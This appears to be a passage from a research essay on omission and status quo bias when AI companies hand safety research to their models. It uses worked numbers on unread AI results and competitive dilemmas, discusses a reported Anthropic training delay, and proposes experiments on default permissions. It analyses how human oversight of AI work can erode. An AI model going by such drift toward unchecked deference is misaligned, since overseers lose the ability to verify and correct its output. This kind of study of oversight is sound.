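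Suppose a safety team's AI agents produce 250 research results in January, such as tests of whether a training method makes models more honest. The team's reviewers can properly check 200 results a month. When the team set up the system, few results went unchecked, so the team decided to count as evidence any result that nobody had read within 48 hours. The agents then produce 20% more results each month, while the number of reviewers stays the same.

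| Month | Results | Accepted unread | Share unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| April | 432 | 232 | 54% |
| July | 746 | 546 | 73% |
| October | 1,290 | 1,090 | 84% |
| Next January | 2,229 | 2,029 | 91% |

The team has deferred to its models on nine tenths of its evidence simply by not hiring more reviewers. To check everything again, it would have to hire eleven times as many reviewers or throw away 91% of its output. Either step would be drastic, and somebody would have to propose it and take responsibility for the research it delayed.

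Suppose that carrying on in this way now brings a 9% chance of catastrophe. Going back to full checking would bring a 4% chance, since slower research would leave outside dangers in place for longer. A manager who treated the harms equally would go back. Another manager gives harm that follows from her own intervention three times the weight of harm that follows from leaving things alone. She weighs going back at 3 × 4 = 12 against 9 for carrying on, so she carries on. If someone had proposed the whole change to her a year earlier, she would have weighed it at 3 × 9 = 27 against 4 and refused. The bias that would have led her to reject the arrangement now leads her to keep it, at more than twice the risk of going back.

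The doing–allowing distinction does little to defend her, because on most accounts a company that keeps running an AI and using its results does harm, rather than allows it, if a faulty result gets someone killed. The extra moral weight given to doing harm would then apply to carrying on at least as much as to going back.

The example depends on the 48-hour rule. If a result counted only after someone had read it, faster agents would make the queue longer, and somebody would have to act to let unread results through. The manager's omission bias would then favor keeping the checks. A company worried about drifting into deference to AI can use this bias by making an AI's permissions expire unless a person renews them, though people may come to renew them without thinking.

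Drift can also change the risks. People who only review research gradually lose the ability to do it, and their reviews may still sound competent long afterward. If the staff have lost so much skill that going back would carry a 12% risk, carrying on at 9% is safer, although letting things get that far was a mistake. Keeping trained staff in reserve won't preserve their skills unless they keep doing some of the work.

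Bentham's Bulldog expects that even a gradual handoff will involve some distinct decisions, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system. An AI company would face its own, such as whether to let a model train its successor without supervision. Omission bias could still make managers hesitate over these decisions. But if the handoff has gone far enough by then, most of their evidence will be research that nobody at the company has read.

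### Pressures to go ahead

Competition also makes deference more likely, whatever defaults a company sets. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma.

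Suppose two equally matched companies can each defer to their models early, and each one that does adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both. Each company values winning the market as much as a 5-point reduction in that risk, and minds losing it as much as a 5-point increase. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to the first company.

| | Second company waits | Second company defers |
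|---|---|---|
| First company waits | 0 | −8 |
| First company defers | +2 | −6 |

Each company does better by deferring to its models, whatever the other does. Both therefore defer and end up at −6, when they would have had 0 if both had waited. This happens even if neither company is biased or mistaken about the risks, so a manager with better judgment would not solve the problem, though a binding agreement or a law would.

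Competition also makes it hard to infer a manager's weight *w* from her choices. Suppose deferring carries an 8% risk and not deferring carries 10%. A manager with a weight of 2 would refuse to defer, since 2 × 8 = 16 is more than 10. But if the commercial gain from deferring is worth 7 points to her, she defers, since 16 is less than 10 + 7 = 17. An observer who overlooked the money would conclude that her weight was below 1.25. Companies could therefore be deferring too much even though the people in them have a strong omission bias.

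Competition can also encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but thinks it has a serious drawback, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to produce it, which encourages everyone else to hurry.

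Confidence that AI can be made safe is another pressure on the decision. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to take this position, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. A motive to believe something doesn't make it false. But people who think careful work can't make AI safe are less likely to join an AI company or stay at one, so the people deciding whether to hand off safety work will tend to be more hopeful.

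Even without such a tendency, an industry can defer too early when the typical company in it would not, because the most optimistic company may decide for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose deferring carries a 12% risk and not deferring 10%, and each of five companies has a one in five chance of wrongly estimating the first risk at below 10%. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them defers is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they all rely on the same flawed tests, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance falls towards 20%.

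Finally, companies reward people for building new models, which bring in customers and make their builders' reputations, but not for preventing a disaster by delaying. Redwood worries about a bias towards training ever stronger models, with safety as a possible excuse, as well as the bias towards delaying a handoff. A company with both biases would be too willing to train stronger models and too reluctant to hand safety work to its models, and each mistake would make the other more dangerous.

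### A pause that needed defending

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's main reasons were to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to alignment and related projects.

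Amodei made a point of saying that no incident had prompted the delay. That summer, by contrast, OpenAI's Sam Altman had given an obvious reason for pausing training, saying that a security breach had forced his company to do so. Because Anthropic's business is training models, it had to justify the delay but would hardly have needed to explain starting on schedule. A manager with a strong omission bias would have found it easier to let the training begin.

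This is only one case, though, and it concerns building a stronger model, not handing safety work to an existing one. Amodei also presented the delay as a first step towards rules he wants Congress to adopt, so some of what looks like a defence may be promotion.

Investors did not obviously punish the company either. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. We can't tell from a few hours of trading what investors thought of the delay, because the same essay contained several other announcements. But the rise is a reason to doubt that slowing down must always hurt a company.

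Critics faulted Amodei both for slowing down too little and for wanting to slow others. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's proposed legislation "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) attacked a related promise not to use each new frontier model to research stronger ones during its first 14 days. He had earlier compared Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and he wrote that the promise was like slowing to 85 when the driver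 ought to stop.

Häggström treats continuing AI development as the act that needs defending. Amodei defends it by arguing that a general halt is "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build AI first and because the benefits of AI are great. They disagree about the risks, but they also start from different defaults, so each thinks the other has more to prove.

The delay may also have looked bigger than it was. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He estimates that a 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it for every new model, postponing the full automation of AI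 research by about two weeks. A manager who judges a pause by how drastic it looks could reject one that would set the company back very little, or overestimate how much a pause achieved.

### The reversal test

A person can check her preference for leaving things alone by imagining the opposite of a proposed change. Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed this test for arguments about human enhancement in *The Reversal Test*. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent, even by a safe and affordable method. We can ask her whether it would be good to make people less intelligent. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level happens to be about right. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

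The reasoning is that average intelligence could have been at many levels, and few of them can be the best. The Alignment Forum's *reversal test* applies the same idea to human lifespan and quotes Bostrom and Ord's warning that the test does not show that preferring the status quo is always unjustified.

A manager can apply the test to the share of safety research that her team accepts unread. Say the share is 30%, and she opposes both 20% and 40%. She may have a good reason, for example that the unread 30% consists of routine results that a benchmark can score. But if she gave the same reason when the share was 10% and again when it was 20%, she is probably defending whatever the share happens to be.

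Bostrom and Ord also describe a second version, the double reversal test. A chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, so people accept a permanent treatment that offsets the damage. Years later the chemical disappears, and people will become more intelligent than they ever were unless they prevent it. Hardly anyone would want to prevent it, yet many people would have objected to using the treatment to reach the same level of intelligence in the first place.

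To apply this to deference, imagine a manager who refuses to give an AI a safety task, although the risk of catastrophe would be 4% with the AI and is 10% with her human team. An illness then keeps the team at home for three months, and the AI has to take over. When the team recovers, the risks are the same as before. If she thinks people should do the task at those odds, she should return it to the team. If she would leave it with the AI, she was objecting to making the change.

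Someone who favours AI can use the test too. Suppose an AI already does the task at a 10% risk, people could do it at 4%, and he sees no reason to change an arrangement that works. He can ask himself whether he would give the task to the AI at those odds if people were doing it now. If he wouldn't, status quo bias is making him keep deferring to the AI, and this time it adds six percentage points to the risk.

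Sometimes there is a good reason to refuse both changes. Switching may be dangerous because people make mistakes while they learn a new system. If switching adds 3 percentage points of risk in either direction, it makes sense to leave the task where it is whenever the two risks are less than 3 points apart. But that can't explain refusing to switch from a 10% risk to a 4% risk.

A manager could reasonably refuse to hand a task to an AI because she might never get it back. But that risk gives her no reason to leave the task with an AI that already has it. If anything, she should take it back while she still can.

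A manager who would refuse to hand over the task at 4% against 10%, and would also take it back at those odds, is consistent, but passing the test doesn't make her right. Her *w* must be above 2.5, and she still needs a reason for that. Failing the test doesn't prove a bias, either. Philosophers have argued since 2006 that it works in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and a believer in the doing–allowing distinction might say that any harm that followed from her own change would be harm she had done. But she would have to say the same about taking a task away from an AI as about giving it one, and many people who worry about deference would not want to.

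### An experiment that could separate the motives

Most of the experiments on vaccines, drugs and radiologists studied parents, students or mock jurors. AI developers and officials know more about the risks and have more to gain or lose, so they may choose differently. An experiment on them should vary which option is the default separately from which option causes the harm, and keep the stated risks equal.

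For example, each participant could read about a hospital network that attackers are trying to break into. One way to protect it is to rewrite its software, which might introduce a fatal fault. The other is to leave the software alone and watch for attacks, but one might be missed. Each option has a 4% chance of killing the same number of patients. In half of the versions, an AI would rewrite the software and people would watch for attacks. In the other half, they would swap roles. Either the AI or the people get the job by default, unless the participant steps in. The table shows whom a participant would choose if she had only one motive.

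| Gets the job by default | Would rewrite the software | Omission bias | Avoiding doing harm | Algorithm aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | AI | People | People | People |
| People | People | People | AI | People |
| AI | AI | AI | People | People |
| AI | People | AI | AI | People |

The top row shows how people usually picture a handoff. All three motives lead to the same choice there, so we can't infer the motive from a refusal to defer. In the other rows, the motives don't all lead to the same choice. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would have no preference in any row.

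To measure *w*, the researchers could lower the AI's stated risk until the participant chose the AI. If she switched when the AI's risk was 2% and the people's was still 4%, her weight would be 2. The researchers should also ask what she thinks the real risks are, since some participants in the vaccination experiments seem not to have believed the figures. To distinguish omission bias from status quo bias, another version could have the job pass from the people to the AI, or from the AI to the people, unless the participant renewed the current arrangement.

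The experiment would need only about 340 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if changing the default raised the share who chose the AI from 50% to 65%. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who number four times that, would be a poor sample because they have already said they want the option of slowing down.

People may also behave differently in hypothetical medical scenarios, where they face no pressure from competitors. An AI company could run a more realistic test on its own staff. It could choose several hundred permissions that its AI agents already have and let a random half expire after a month unless somebody renewed them. The rest would continue until somebody withdrew them. If the staff weighed only the risks and benefits, about the same share of permissions should survive in both groups, apart from a few that people forgot. A large difference would mean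 that many permissions survived or expired because of the default. The company should begin with permissions that could do little damage if nobody reviewed them.
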